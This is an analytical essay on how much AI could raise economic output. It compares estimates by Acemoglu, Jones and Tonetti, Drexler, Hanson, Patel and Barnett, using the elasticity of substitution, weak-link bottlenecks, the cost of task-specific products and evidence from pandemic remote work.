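Hulten's theorem is a first-order approximation, so it is accurate for small changes but less so for large ones. Korinek and colleagues warn that it may not be accurate enough if the gains from AI are very large, but the error is minor for the estimates above. With the constant-σ formula used for the bakery, Aghion and Bunel's inputs give 7.7 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and 8.1 percent if it is 1, compared with 6.8 percent from Hulten's theorem. So the approximation can't explain why Acemoglu's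 estimate is so low.

Hulten's formula understates the gain more when a task becomes extremely cheap. For a task that makes up 2 percent of costs, the formula never gives a gain above 2 percent. But making the task free would raise output by 4.1 percent with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and without limit with an elasticity of 1. Acemoglu's version of the formula also can't be used to work out how broad AI must be to double world product, because it would give a gain of only 53.5 percent even if AI did every task and saved all the labour.

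A more important omission is research. Acemoglu leaves out discoveries that AI might help scientists make because he thinks large advances of this kind are unlikely to affect the economy within ten years. Aghion and Bunel leave them out too, and say that their estimate may therefore be too low. Such discoveries could also affect how long the gains last. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity while people were adopting it, and then the gains stopped. The formula counts only this kind of gain. The dynamo led to many further inventions, and the microscope made research more productive, so both could keep raising productivity for much longer.

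Forecasts that count AI's effects on innovation tend to be higher. MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*, the announcement of a talk by the economist Jonathan Haskel, gives a central estimate of up to 1 percentage point a year for American labour productivity and about 0.3 points for Europe. Acemoglu may still be right to ignore research over short periods. Korinek and colleagues include it in their model, and it adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030 even in the most extreme of their three scenarios. They say this is probably a lower bound, because they leave out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up.

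The formula also counts only savings on work that people already do, so it misses new products and new kinds of jobs. Acemoglu agrees that these could raise productivity more than the savings he counts, but in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* he says of the new tasks, "I don't think we know those yet." He also expects some new uses of AI to be harmful, such as deepfakes and automated attacks on computer systems. These can raise GDP, because their targets pay for better defences, while leaving people worse off. In a calculation he calls very speculative, AI appears to raise GDP by 2 percent but lowers welfare by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of consumption.

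That reply is reasonable for a forecast of the next few years, but it is a weaker argument for a limit on what AI could do, because people in 1900 couldn't have named most of the jobs electricity would create either.

### A forecast for the AI of 2024

Acemoglu has barely changed his estimate as AI has improved. In June 2026, he still expected a ten-year gain of about 0.55 percent, the same figure as in the first draft of his paper in April 2024 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). In April 2026, he said that widespread automation wouldn't happen in the next few years, contrary to predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*).

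Even if automation is as slow as Acemoglu expects, his estimate of 0.55 percent could be wrong. The economist Tyler Cowen already doubted the estimate in the paper's draft. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he said he would have found a gain of 0.71 percentage points a year plausible, but the draft's main estimate was 0.71 percent over a decade, or 0.07 points a year.

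Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree with Acemoglu that economies respond slowly to new technology, and they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. But they think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, and they suggest growth of 4 to 5 percent a year as a reasonable baseline for rich countries. If growth without AI would have been 2 percent a year, growth of 4 percent would make an economy about 21 percent larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been, compared with Acemoglu's highest estimate for GDP of 1.56 percent.

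## The view that unimproved tasks cap the gain, however good AI becomes at the rest

Acemoglu expects AI to do little of the economy's work within ten years. The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti get modest gains even when they assume that AI becomes infinitely good at a third of the economy's work, because the tasks that haven't improved limit output.

In 1967 William Baumol pointed out that industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while services, whose productivity rises more slowly, take up more of it. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies this to automation and concludes that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one of the paper's examples, machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks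 every year, until people do almost none. Growth stays steady throughout. Workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the machines' work becomes so cheap that a limited share of spending goes on it.

### Infinite productivity at some tasks

In the March 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks while the people and machines on all the other tasks stayed where they were and produced as much as before.

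The answer comes from the constant-σ formula behind the bakery table. Call total output Y, the amount of improved work A and the amount of all other work B, and measure each so that it starts at 1. If the improved tasks have a cost share of s, then

Y^(−p) = s × A^(−p) + (1 − s) × B^(−p), where p = (1 − σ)/σ

Cost shares serve as the weights because, by Hulten's theorem, a small improvement of 1 percent in A has to raise output by about s percent. When σ is below one, p is positive, so A^(−p) means 1 divided by a power of A. As A grows without limit, this term shrinks to zero. B is still 1, which leaves

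Y^(−p) = 1 − s

Raising both sides to the power −1/p gives

Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Since output started at 1, Y is the multiple by which it grows. For the bakery with σ at 0.5, Y is 2, which matches the 200 loaves in the earlier table. As σ approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, and so does output.

The table gives this multiple for Jones and Tonetti's two examples, software and cognitive work, and for an AI that does all but 5 percent of the economy's work.

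| Tasks that AI does infinitely well | Cost share | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.007 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.4 |
| Almost everything | 95% | 2.7 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Unlimited free software would therefore raise American output by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if σ is 0.25. In the discussion of Hulten's theorem, a free task of the same size added 4.1 percent, about twice the 2 percent here, because that calculation also let the freed workers and equipment move to other tasks.

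Labour receives two-thirds of American GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of that pays for cognitive work that AI could do on a computer. With their preferred σ of 0.3, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, the formula gives a gain of 19 percent. (The paper prints 18 percent, but Conversable Economist reports that Jones's published essay has 19.) The gain for the world would be smaller, because workers receive only 52.6 percent of world product. If half of that pays for cognitive work, the formula gives 14 percent, or about $18 trillion a year.

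These results depend heavily on σ. The same AI would raise American output by 50 percent if σ were 0.5 and more than triple it if σ were 0.75.

How good the AI is matters much less. With σ at 0.3, an AI that doubled the amount of cognitive work would raise American output by 14 percent, and one that increased it tenfold would raise output by 18.9 percent, just short of the 19 percent maximum. Jones makes the same point with computers. We each have about 100 million times more transistors on our desks than people had in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test.

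Under the formula, output falls much more when a task becomes less productive than it rises when the task improves. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, quotes two results from a recent version of Jones and Tonetti's work. If tasks worth 1 percent of GDP become ten times more productive, output rises by less than 1 percent. If they become ten times less productive, output immediately falls by 68 percent. These figures fit the formula with σ at 0.2. The fall is that large only because nobody has had time to respond. Once enough workers had moved to the failing tasks, the loss would be about 6 percent.

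Neely gives the real-world example of a new router at one radio facility in Arkansas that flooded the American aviation network with data in November 2026 and stopped flights across the country. Jones worries about deliberate damage, such as someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system. Weak links may therefore delay AI's benefits while its dangers still arrive early. If he is right, a narrow AI could lower world output by much more than it could raise it.

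### Why widening automation matters more than deepening it

Jones and Tonetti also use the model to explain past growth. They estimate machines' lead, which is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs, from this equation:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × machines' lead

Baseline growth is people's own improvement plus gains from other sources, such as better-quality products.

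In American private business, TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, and capital received 35 percent of income on average. To estimate the baseline, Jones and Tonetti use an automation rate of 1.7 percent, meaning that machines take over 1.7 percent of people's remaining tasks each year. When machines take over a task, the same workers cover fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets more labour. With σ at 0.3, this alone would have raised workers' productivity by 2.4 percent a year (1.7 ÷ 0.7). By Jones and Tonetti's measure it actually rose by 2.3 percent, which puts baseline growth at −0.1 percent. Machines must therefore have accounted for all the growth in TFP, and because capital received only 35 percent of income, this required a lead of about 3.6 points a year.

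People haven't become better at their work in seventy years, apart from the effect of longer schooling, which the official statistics already take out. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate today would be than one in 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer, and the answer is probably not much.

The equation also explains why 87 percent of TFP growth, or 1.0 of the 1.2 percentage points a year, would have disappeared if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Machines would have kept improving at their old tasks, but that work would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023, rather than the actual 42 percent. Even a large lead adds very little growth when it is multiplied by a share that small.

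Making machines better at tasks they already do therefore brings smaller and smaller gains. Automating more tasks keeps growth going because machines start to improve work on which the economy still spends a lot. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did a third of all tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, yet labour still received 58 percent of income for doing the rest. An AI company that keeps improving a contract-review product will soon add little to output, even if lawyers like the product, and would add more by moving into work that AI doesn't yet do.

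This history is only as reliable as ChatGPT's estimates of the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list essential tasks that existed in an industry both in 1950 and today, then estimate how far each was automated in different years. The table shows how the results for private business change under other assumptions. The figures are minimums if machines tend to take over the tasks on which human labour is expensive.

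| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead, points a year | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 | 57% | 87% | 134% | not given |

A loss of more than 100 percent means TFP would have fallen. The conclusion holds under large changes in σ, but not if ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is far off. If the true rate was half the estimate, baseline growth could explain 1.1 of the 1.2 points, and the data would no longer show that machines improved much faster than people. The estimates have also changed since January, when Jones and Tonetti had a lead of at least 5 points, found that essentially all TFP growth would have disappeared, and warned that the numbers would change.

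I put more weight on the formula than on this history, because the formula gives diminishing returns to deepening whenever σ is below one, regardless of what happened after 1950.

### Two simulations of future growth

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Research produces ideas, which improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. Output then rises and pays for more research, but weak links slow this loop.

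In Jones and Tonetti's first simulation, AI continues the pattern of past automation. Growth in American income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been with steady growth. They ran this simulation with different assumptions about the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. But the paths look the same for the next 75 years. So if automation continues at anything like its past pace, whether machines can eventually do the last few tasks, such as teaching kindergarten, would make almost no difference to growth this century.

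In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, when income per person is about 2.4 times what steady growth would have produced. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so that date is best read as the point where the model stops being useful.

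The dates in this simulation are probably too early even if its assumptions are right. It starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent a year, and actual American growth is still far below that.

The two futures differ so much mainly because of the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback loop in a number, Φ (phi), which is approximately

Φ ≈ (people's rate of improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / initial growth rate

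Growth eventually settles at a constant rate if Φ is below one and keeps accelerating if Φ is above one. With people improving by 0.5 percent a year, initial growth of 3 percent and σ at 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7 percent gives a Φ of about 1, and a rate of 4 percent gives about 2. So if machines took over the remaining tasks only a little more than twice as fast as in the past, a very slow acceleration would become an explosion within forty years.

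The numbers changed again in later versions. On slides from May 2026, Jones shows growth reaching 13 percent by 2040 in the fast simulation, while the slow one barely changes. Jones and Tonetti released another version in November.

Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect something in between. In his essay on AI and the economic future, Jones takes seriously the possibility that growth won't accelerate at all. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all transformed the economy, yet American income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the next one.

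Even so, Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. In the published essay, which Huxiu translated into Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), he writes that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. Jones has been a paid Anthropic employee since June 30, 2026, but he finished the essay before the company approached him.

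### Whether general-purpose AI removes the weak links

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, objected in July 2026 that past machines took over tasks a few at a time, whereas a general-purpose AI could take over many at once. He thinks AI crossed an important threshold about a decade ago, when researchers moved from systems that learned single tasks to systems whose learning carries over between tasks. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect.

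Jones and Tonetti list tasks they expect people to keep doing for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires. McCluskey's evidence includes a chart by the AI evaluator METR, which shows AI completing longer and longer tasks.

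The model allows this. If machines take over every task, growth explodes, and McCluskey thinks Jones and Tonetti's equations would produce his forecast if he put in his own assumptions. He rejects the assumption that automation will continue at a pace similar to the past. The model contains no argument for that assumption, and AI's recent progress is a good reason to doubt it, at least for cognitive work.

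But mastering all cognitive work at once wouldn't get past Jones and Tonetti's 19 percent limit, because they already assume that AI does every cognitive task infinitely well from the first day. To exceed it, McCluskey also needs robots that can do general physical work about as well as a typical person. He expects them around the end of this decade, while he takes the slow simulation to imply the 2040s or later. He thinks this difference explains approximately all of the disagreement about growth. He argues that robots now need mainly more computing power, more data and ordinary hardware engineering, but this part of his case is weaker because he is largely extrapolating to physical work from progress on cognitive tasks.

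Another criticism is that the model doesn't allow research to be aimed at particular tasks. Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that, in the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, and the tasks that are hardest to automate stay the hardest. In practice, companies would direct their research at whatever was holding output back. The model implies that they would have a strong reason to, since spending shifts towards weak links as everything else becomes cheap. That should speed up automation, but a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick solution. Jones's example is self-driving cars, which are still spreading gradually more than twenty years after the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for them in 2005.

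Coey also questions the assumption that either a person or a machine does each task. Many people use AI to do their own work better, and if they do so on the weak links, the limit rises. Suppose AI does all cognitive work infinitely well and also makes the other two-thirds of the economy 20 percent more productive. With σ at 0.3, output rises by 43 percent, compared with 19 percent from the cognitive work alone. The 20 percent improvement in everything else therefore adds slightly more than infinite productivity at cognitive work does.

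Even with capable robots, some weak links would remain. McCluskey expects them to be things like energy. He argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the limit, but the formula applies to anything essential that doesn't improve. Conversable Economist notes that AI won't create more land or natural resources. Robots could build more power stations, so an energy shortage might last only a few years, but output would still depend on how easily the economy could do without whatever remained scarce.

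## The view that many narrow products could together do most work

In Jones and Tonetti's model, output depends only on which tasks machines do and how well they do them, so it doesn't matter whether one AI system does all the automated tasks or each task has its own product. Thousands of companies might therefore be able to remove the economy's weak links one at a time without a generally capable AI, with one product for checking invoices, another for wiring houses and another for looking after patients at night. Whether that could happen depends on how much it costs to build so many products and make them work together.

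### AI services that build other services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that AI could eventually do every kind of work without any single system that does everything. He calls this comprehensive AI services. Customers want particular services, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and neither of these needs every skill. Drexler is mainly interested in safety, because he thinks specialised services would be easier to test and control than one all-purpose agent, but his argument also applies to output.

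Companies already divide work among specialists. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants and mechanical engineers, who trained separately because most of what each of them knows is of little use to the others. Drexler expects AI to specialise for the same reason. His example is a translation system that contained thousands of small, identical networks, which came to specialise in different aspects of language during training. But these networks were all part of one system, so the example also suggests that a single product can contain many specialists.

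Drexler pictures tasks as points on a map and services as tiles that cover parts of it. When a customer brings a task that no tile covers, another service trains a new system to do it. The first use is slow and expensive because training takes data and computing power, but later uses are cheap. If training fails, a broader and more expensive research service looks for a new method.

Building AI is also a set of tasks, so AI services can take over more and more of it. Drexler expected people to keep supplying fundamental ideas for some time, but thought that even partly automating research could greatly speed up building and testing new systems. If each new product became much cheaper to build, many more tasks would be worth automating.

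Each product in this scheme can be narrow, but the collection still needs broad competence somewhere, because a service that can build a product for any task has to understand any task well enough to find the right data and judge the result. Drexler accepts this, and says that a complete set of services that could keep extending itself would be general AI. His argument is therefore more useful for understanding how companies might organise very capable AI than for judging how easily they could do without it.

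### Hanson's many separate tools

The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar view from the history of innovation. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he says that most of the value of tools comes from many specific ones, and relatively little from the most general. The same pattern holds for inventions such as locomotives, which became faster and more efficient mostly through small improvements, with the biggest jumps making up a small part of the total. Hanson expects intelligence to be similar, with AI becoming broader gradually as researchers add tools that are each good at a few things. He says he would change his mind if a better overall design made AI systems ten or a hundred times better, rather than 10 percent better.

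Hanson's forecasts have done badly so far. In the interview he said human-level AI was at least a century away, and AI has since advanced far faster than that would suggest. *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, a 2016 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, compares machine learning to a new pipe technology that is worth using only for the very largest pipes. If most of the value of pipes comes from small ones, the technology can't save much in total, even if its demonstrations are spectacular.

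The comparison was reasonable in 2016, when firms needed a lot of data and scarce specialists to use the new methods. Hanson had heard that most firms would do better with simple statistics on tidier data. Language models have since removed much of the need for data and specialists. For example, a small firm can now use the same model to draft a letter and sort a spreadsheet.

But the pipe comparison is a problem for the idea that separate products could do most work. If much of the economy's spending goes on small tasks, somebody has to pay to build a product for each one.

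### Tasks too small for their own product

An example with invented numbers shows how this cost limits automation. Suppose the world spends $60 trillion a year on work, divided equally among six groups of tasks. The first group has 100 very large tasks, and each later group has ten times as many tasks, each a tenth of the size. An AI product for a single task costs $100 million a year to build, sell and keep up to date, and it saves a fifth of what people now spend on that task.

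The alternative is a general model that saves the same fifth and costs $500 billion a year, plus $1 million a year to adapt it to each task.

| Yearly spending on each task | Number of tasks | Yearly saving on each | Worth a separate product? | Worth adapting the general model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100 | $20 billion | yes | yes |
| $10 billion | 1,000 | $2 billion | yes | yes |
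| $1 billion | 10,000 | $200 million | yes | yes |
| $100 million | 100,000 | $20 million | no | yes |
| $10 million | 1 million | $2 million | no | yes |
| $1 million | 10 million | $200,000 | no | no |

About 11,000 separate products would cover half of all spending on work. The other half is spread over 11 million tasks, none of which would repay the cost of its own product. The general model would cover 83 percent of spending. It costs as much as 5,000 separate products, so companies would waste money if they used it only for the 100 largest tasks.

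The separate products would save $4.9 trillion a year after subtracting their own cost, or about 4 percent of today's world output. The general model would save $8.4 trillion, or between 6 and 7 percent. If AI saved 80 percent of the cost of each task, the gains would rise to 18 and 30 percent, but each approach would still cover the same tasks as before. These estimates assume that the people and equipment AI frees are put to equally useful work elsewhere.

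If AI made separate products cheaper to build, as Drexler expects, each tenfold fall in their cost would let them cover another sixth of spending. At $1 million each, they would cover as much as the general model. But a service that could build a good product for almost any task at that price would probably need to be quite general itself.

The results also depend on how much of the economy's spending goes to small tasks. In the first row of the next table, each group receives half as much spending as the group of larger tasks before it, and in the last row it receives twice as much.

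| Where the spending goes | Covered by separate products | Covered by the general model |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly on large tasks | 89% | 98% |
| Equally on each group | 50% | 83% |
| Mostly on small tasks | 11% | 49% |

If Hanson is right about tools, the real economy may be closer to the last row. But his evidence is about innovation in general and doesn't measure spending on each task. The size of a task also depends on the technology. Invoicing for dentists and invoicing for builders are two small tasks if they need different software, but one larger task if the same software works for both.

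### The cost of joining products

Separate products also have to pass work to one another. Suppose an insurance claim goes through ten steps, each taking a clerk six minutes. If ten products do the steps instantly, but a clerk spends three minutes checking each result and passing it on, the claim still takes 30 minutes of human work, half as much as before. If one product did all ten steps and the clerk checked only the final result, the claim would take three minutes.

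*How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson's 2019 Overcoming Bias post on Drexler's report, quotes critics who think costs like these would favour broader systems. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expects separate services to arrive first, but thinks a single general agent would outperform them at most tasks once somebody can build one. Another critic argues that many complex tasks don't divide neatly into parts. If many services need similar abilities, combining them would probably be more efficient, and coordinating separate services on a new task takes a broad understanding of the world. Peter McCluskey uses the example of curing cancer. Drexler wants people to split the problem into narrower goals and check each one, which McCluskey thinks could deliver the cure hours or months later than a single agent would.

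Hanson replies that people have made this mistake about companies before. Marx expected a few giant firms to take over the economy, but most firms stayed much smaller. A firm tends to make something itself when that thing has to fit closely with the firm's other decisions, or when a contract with a supplier would be hard to write. Otherwise, the firm usually buys it. Hanson thinks the same considerations will determine how broad AI services become.

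This is a good reason to doubt that one product will do everything. But firms can buy from one another partly because their employees can explain what they need, notice misunderstandings and deal with problems that their contracts don't cover. A collection of narrow AI products would still need people to do this, or an AI broad enough to replace them.

### Tasks with little data

Some tasks are worth automating but produce too little data for AI to learn them well. In *Data-Driven Automation*, the MIT economists Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy in which this shortage limits automation. In the model, doing a task produces data that makes machines better at it, though each extra piece of data helps less than the last. Firms switch to machines once they are cheaper than workers, so workers produce the data that lets machines replace them.

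In the simplest version of the model, data about one task is useless for every other task. Whether machines eventually take over every task then depends partly on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is below one, they do, because the economy can't do without the tasks that have little data, so it keeps doing them and producing more data about them. If σ is high enough, the economy may instead concentrate on the tasks machines already do well, and people may do some of the others forever.

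Even when machines eventually take over every task, they take a very long time to reach the last ones. With a fixed amount of capital, the share of tasks people do falls as a power of time. For example, if the share is inversely proportional to time and falls to 50 percent after 10 years, it will be 25 percent after 20 years, 12.5 percent after 40 and about 6 percent after 80. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but people would do them more cheaply. If the economy can build more capital, growth eventually explodes.

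Farboodi and colleagues then let data about one task improve machines' performance on others. If these links connect all the tasks, directly or through other tasks, machines eventually do all of them, whatever σ is. This could still take a long time, because machines may improve rapidly at a core of closely related tasks that attracts most of the capital, while little useful data reaches the rest of the economy. Programming looks like part of such a core today, since workers have handed more of it to AI than of other office tasks.

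In this model, separate products could eventually do all the work even if each learned only from its own task. But the model assumes that machines will learn any task well enough if they get enough data, so it isn't evidence that they will. It also leaves out the cost of building each product, which would make the many small tasks even slower to automate.

### Training for each task or generalising from others

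The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *AGI safety from first principles*, distinguishes two ways for an AI to become good at many tasks. Developers can train it specifically for each task, which he calls the task-based approach, or it can learn to handle new tasks with little or no specific training. A collection of separate products relies on the task-based approach. In the invented example, even the last group would be worth automating if an AI generalised well enough to need less than $200,000 of adaptation for each task.

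In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI companies still relied heavily on the task-based approach. They paid other companies to build practice environments where models learned skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. People don't need to practice with every piece of software they might use in advance, and Patel thinks a model that could learn on the job as people do wouldn't need to either.

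Patel describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said this was a textbook problem that they could easily train a model to solve. Patel agrees, but he doesn't think it would be worth the cost, because another lab may prepare its slides differently and the same biologist will soon have some other small task. Workers do a hundred things a day that need judgment and knowledge of their workplace, so Patel concludes that companies can't automate even one job by training a model in a fixed set of skills.

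He had already run into the problem in his own work. In a Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) essay that June, he estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools to help produce the podcast. He concluded that it was hard to get humanlike work out of these models, and that large companies weren't being stubborn about AI.

The obvious reply is that an AI company can train a skill once and copy it to every customer, which is cheaper than having each copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. In the invented example, using a browser would be one of the largest tasks, while recognising macrophages on one lab's slides would be among the smallest, or smaller than any of them.

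His conclusion about jobs is probably too strong. Some jobs consist mostly of common tasks, and a model can use an employer's instructions and examples without further training. But the employer has to notice what information the model needs and write it down, whereas a good employee would work out much of it.

### How companies train general models on chosen tasks

Neither approach neatly describes how AI companies train their main models. They train a general model first and then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. For 18 months, its gains came from this later training alone. OpenAI has since fixed its problems with training new base models, so both stages can now contribute.

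This resembles the general model in the invented example because companies spread one very large cost across many uses. But companies still choose which tasks a model practises. If practice on one task helps little with others, the model will be best at the work somebody paid to train it for, and small or unusual tasks will remain expensive to automate.

OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said in a November 2025 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Models can now do many more kinds of work, but that doesn't show whether they generalise better, since companies have also trained them on more tasks. Better evidence would come from work they weren't trained for, such as an unfamiliar job at a company whose methods don't appear in any training data.

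Future AI may combine the two approaches. Patel discusses a suggestion by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that specialised agents could share a common core, learn while doing their separate jobs and send what they learned back to a central model. Customers would still buy narrow products, but the model behind them would become broader as the agents learned. An agent in the biologist's lab could learn to recognise macrophages from her corrections, and nobody would have to build a product for that task.

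## The view that automating computer-based work would be enough

An AI that could use a computer as well as a good office worker would cover many of the small tasks that aren't worth a product of their own, but it couldn't lay bricks or change a dressing. In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett argues that such an AI would transform the economy anyway. He estimates that automating all the work that people can do remotely would roughly double American GDP even on pessimistic assumptions, and he thinks a tenfold increase is more likely.

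### How much work people can do remotely

Barnett started with O*NET, an American government database that lists the tasks in nearly 1,000 occupations. He had GPT-4o label each task as remote or in-person and checked a small random sample of the labels himself. About 34 percent of the tasks were remote, but the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13 percent of occupations, so AI that could do only remote tasks would mostly take over parts of jobs.

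An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman classified whole jobs and found that people could do 37 percent of American jobs entirely from home. Those jobs accounted for 46 percent of all wages. Barnett's figure of 34 percent counts every task equally, so it understates the share of labour costs that goes to remote tasks if those tasks pay better than others, as Dingel and Neiman's results suggest.

His 34 percent is almost the same as the third of American GDP that Jones and Tonetti assign to cognitive work, yet they get a gain of only 19 percent. The gap between 19 percent and a tenfold increase therefore comes mostly from the elasticity of substitution, σ, and has little to do with how much work AI takes over.

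### Inferring substitution from the pandemic

In the spring of 2020, roughly a third of American workers switched to working from home. Barnett reasons that if remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work, output should have collapsed. With a tenth of workers remote beforehand and another third then going home, the constant-σ formula gives a 31 percent fall in output if σ is 0.5 and only a 4 percent fall if σ is 10. American GDP fell by about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that may be because millions of people stopped working. Barnett fitted the formula to American data since 2008 and got a σ of 12.9, which he says to take "with a huge grain of salt".

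But most people who worked from home during the pandemic kept doing the same tasks; accountants, for example, still did accounts. This shows that much office work can be done outside an office, but not that more accounting could make up for missing nurses or bricklayers. The work that stayed in person was the hardest to move, so the pandemic provides the least evidence about the tasks most likely to become weak links. Government payments also supported the economy, and GDP may have missed a fall in quality when, for example, a video call replaced a visit to the doctor.

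Barnett also considers two kinds of indirect evidence. Studies of how easily skilled workers replace unskilled ones suggest a σ of about 4 after correcting for publication bias. For a pessimistic figure, he uses 0.5, which economists often assume for food and other goods. Since other goods can't feed people, he thinks remote and in-person work must be easier to substitute for each other than food and other goods are. But 0.5 isn't a firm lower limit, since Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3.

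### From a doubling to more than tenfold

Let R be the amount of remote work and N the amount of in-person work, both starting at 1. Barnett calculates output from

Y = (0.34 × R^ρ + 0.66 × N^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

This is the formula Jones and Tonetti use, with ρ in place of −p. Barnett supposes that tens of billions of AI workers in data centres increase R by a factor of 100 to 1,000. He also assumes that about half of the people they displace move to in-person work. That takes in-person workers from 66 to 83 percent of the workforce, so N rises to 1.26. With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1, and a hundredfold increase in remote work gives

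Y = 1/(0.34/100 + 0.66/1.26) ≈ 1.9

The table repeats this calculation for other values of σ.

| σ | 100 times the remote work, nobody moves | 100 times, half of displaced workers move | 1,000 times, half move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 12 |
| 4 | 26 | 26 | 241 |
| 10 | 31 | 31 | 303 |

With σ at 0.5, output roughly doubles, and adding more AI workers makes almost no difference. With σ at 10, output grows at least 31-fold, so Barnett's "more than tenfold" is a conservative figure for his optimistic case. Spread over ten years, a doubling would mean about 7 percent annual growth, and a tenfold increase more than 25 percent.

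Whether σ is above or below one matters much more than whether it is 4 or 10, so the pandemic evidence is crucial to the tenfold figure. But output may have held up in 2020 because people can do far more than 34 percent of work remotely, not because remote work easily replaces in-person work. Barnett answers that AI could then take over more work, so the gain would still be very large. It would be large, but far less than tenfold if σ is below one. If half of all work can be done remotely and σ is 0.5, unlimited AI workers at most triple output, even after half of the displaced workers move to in-person work.

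The formula also leaves out capital, so Barnett in effect assumes that the economy will build enough vehicles, machines and buildings for everything the AI and human workers produce.

### Why substitution may get harder

Critics of this calculation point out that a σ measured today describes small changes to today's economy, so it can't rule out a bottleneck once remote work becomes hundreds of times more plentiful.

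A hypothetical health service offers two kinds of consultation, which patients like equally well. An online consultation takes 45 minutes of remote work and 15 minutes of in-person work, such as taking a blood sample. A home visit takes 15 minutes of remote work and 45 minutes of in-person work. Each day the service has 34 hours of remote work and 66 hours of in-person work available, enough for 18 online consultations and 82 home visits.

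If a pandemic forces 33 hours of work to move from in-person to remote, the service switches to 84 online consultations and 16 visits, for the same total of 100. An economist observing this would conclude that remote work is a perfect substitute for in-person work. But each consultation still needs 15 minutes in person, so 66 hours of in-person work allow only 264 consultations, however much remote work AI supplies. The table compares the service with an economy that also starts at 100 but has a constant σ of 10 and moves no workers.

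| Remote work | Health service | Constant σ of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 134 | 133 |
| 5 times | 236 | 229 |
| 10 times | 264 | 385 |
| 100 times | 264 | 3,119 |
| 1,000 times | 264 | about 30,000 |

The pandemic increased remote work about fourfold, if a tenth of workers were remote beforehand. Barnett extrapolates from that to increases of 100 to 1,000 times, but even a fivefold increase would barely help us tell which of the two economies we live in.

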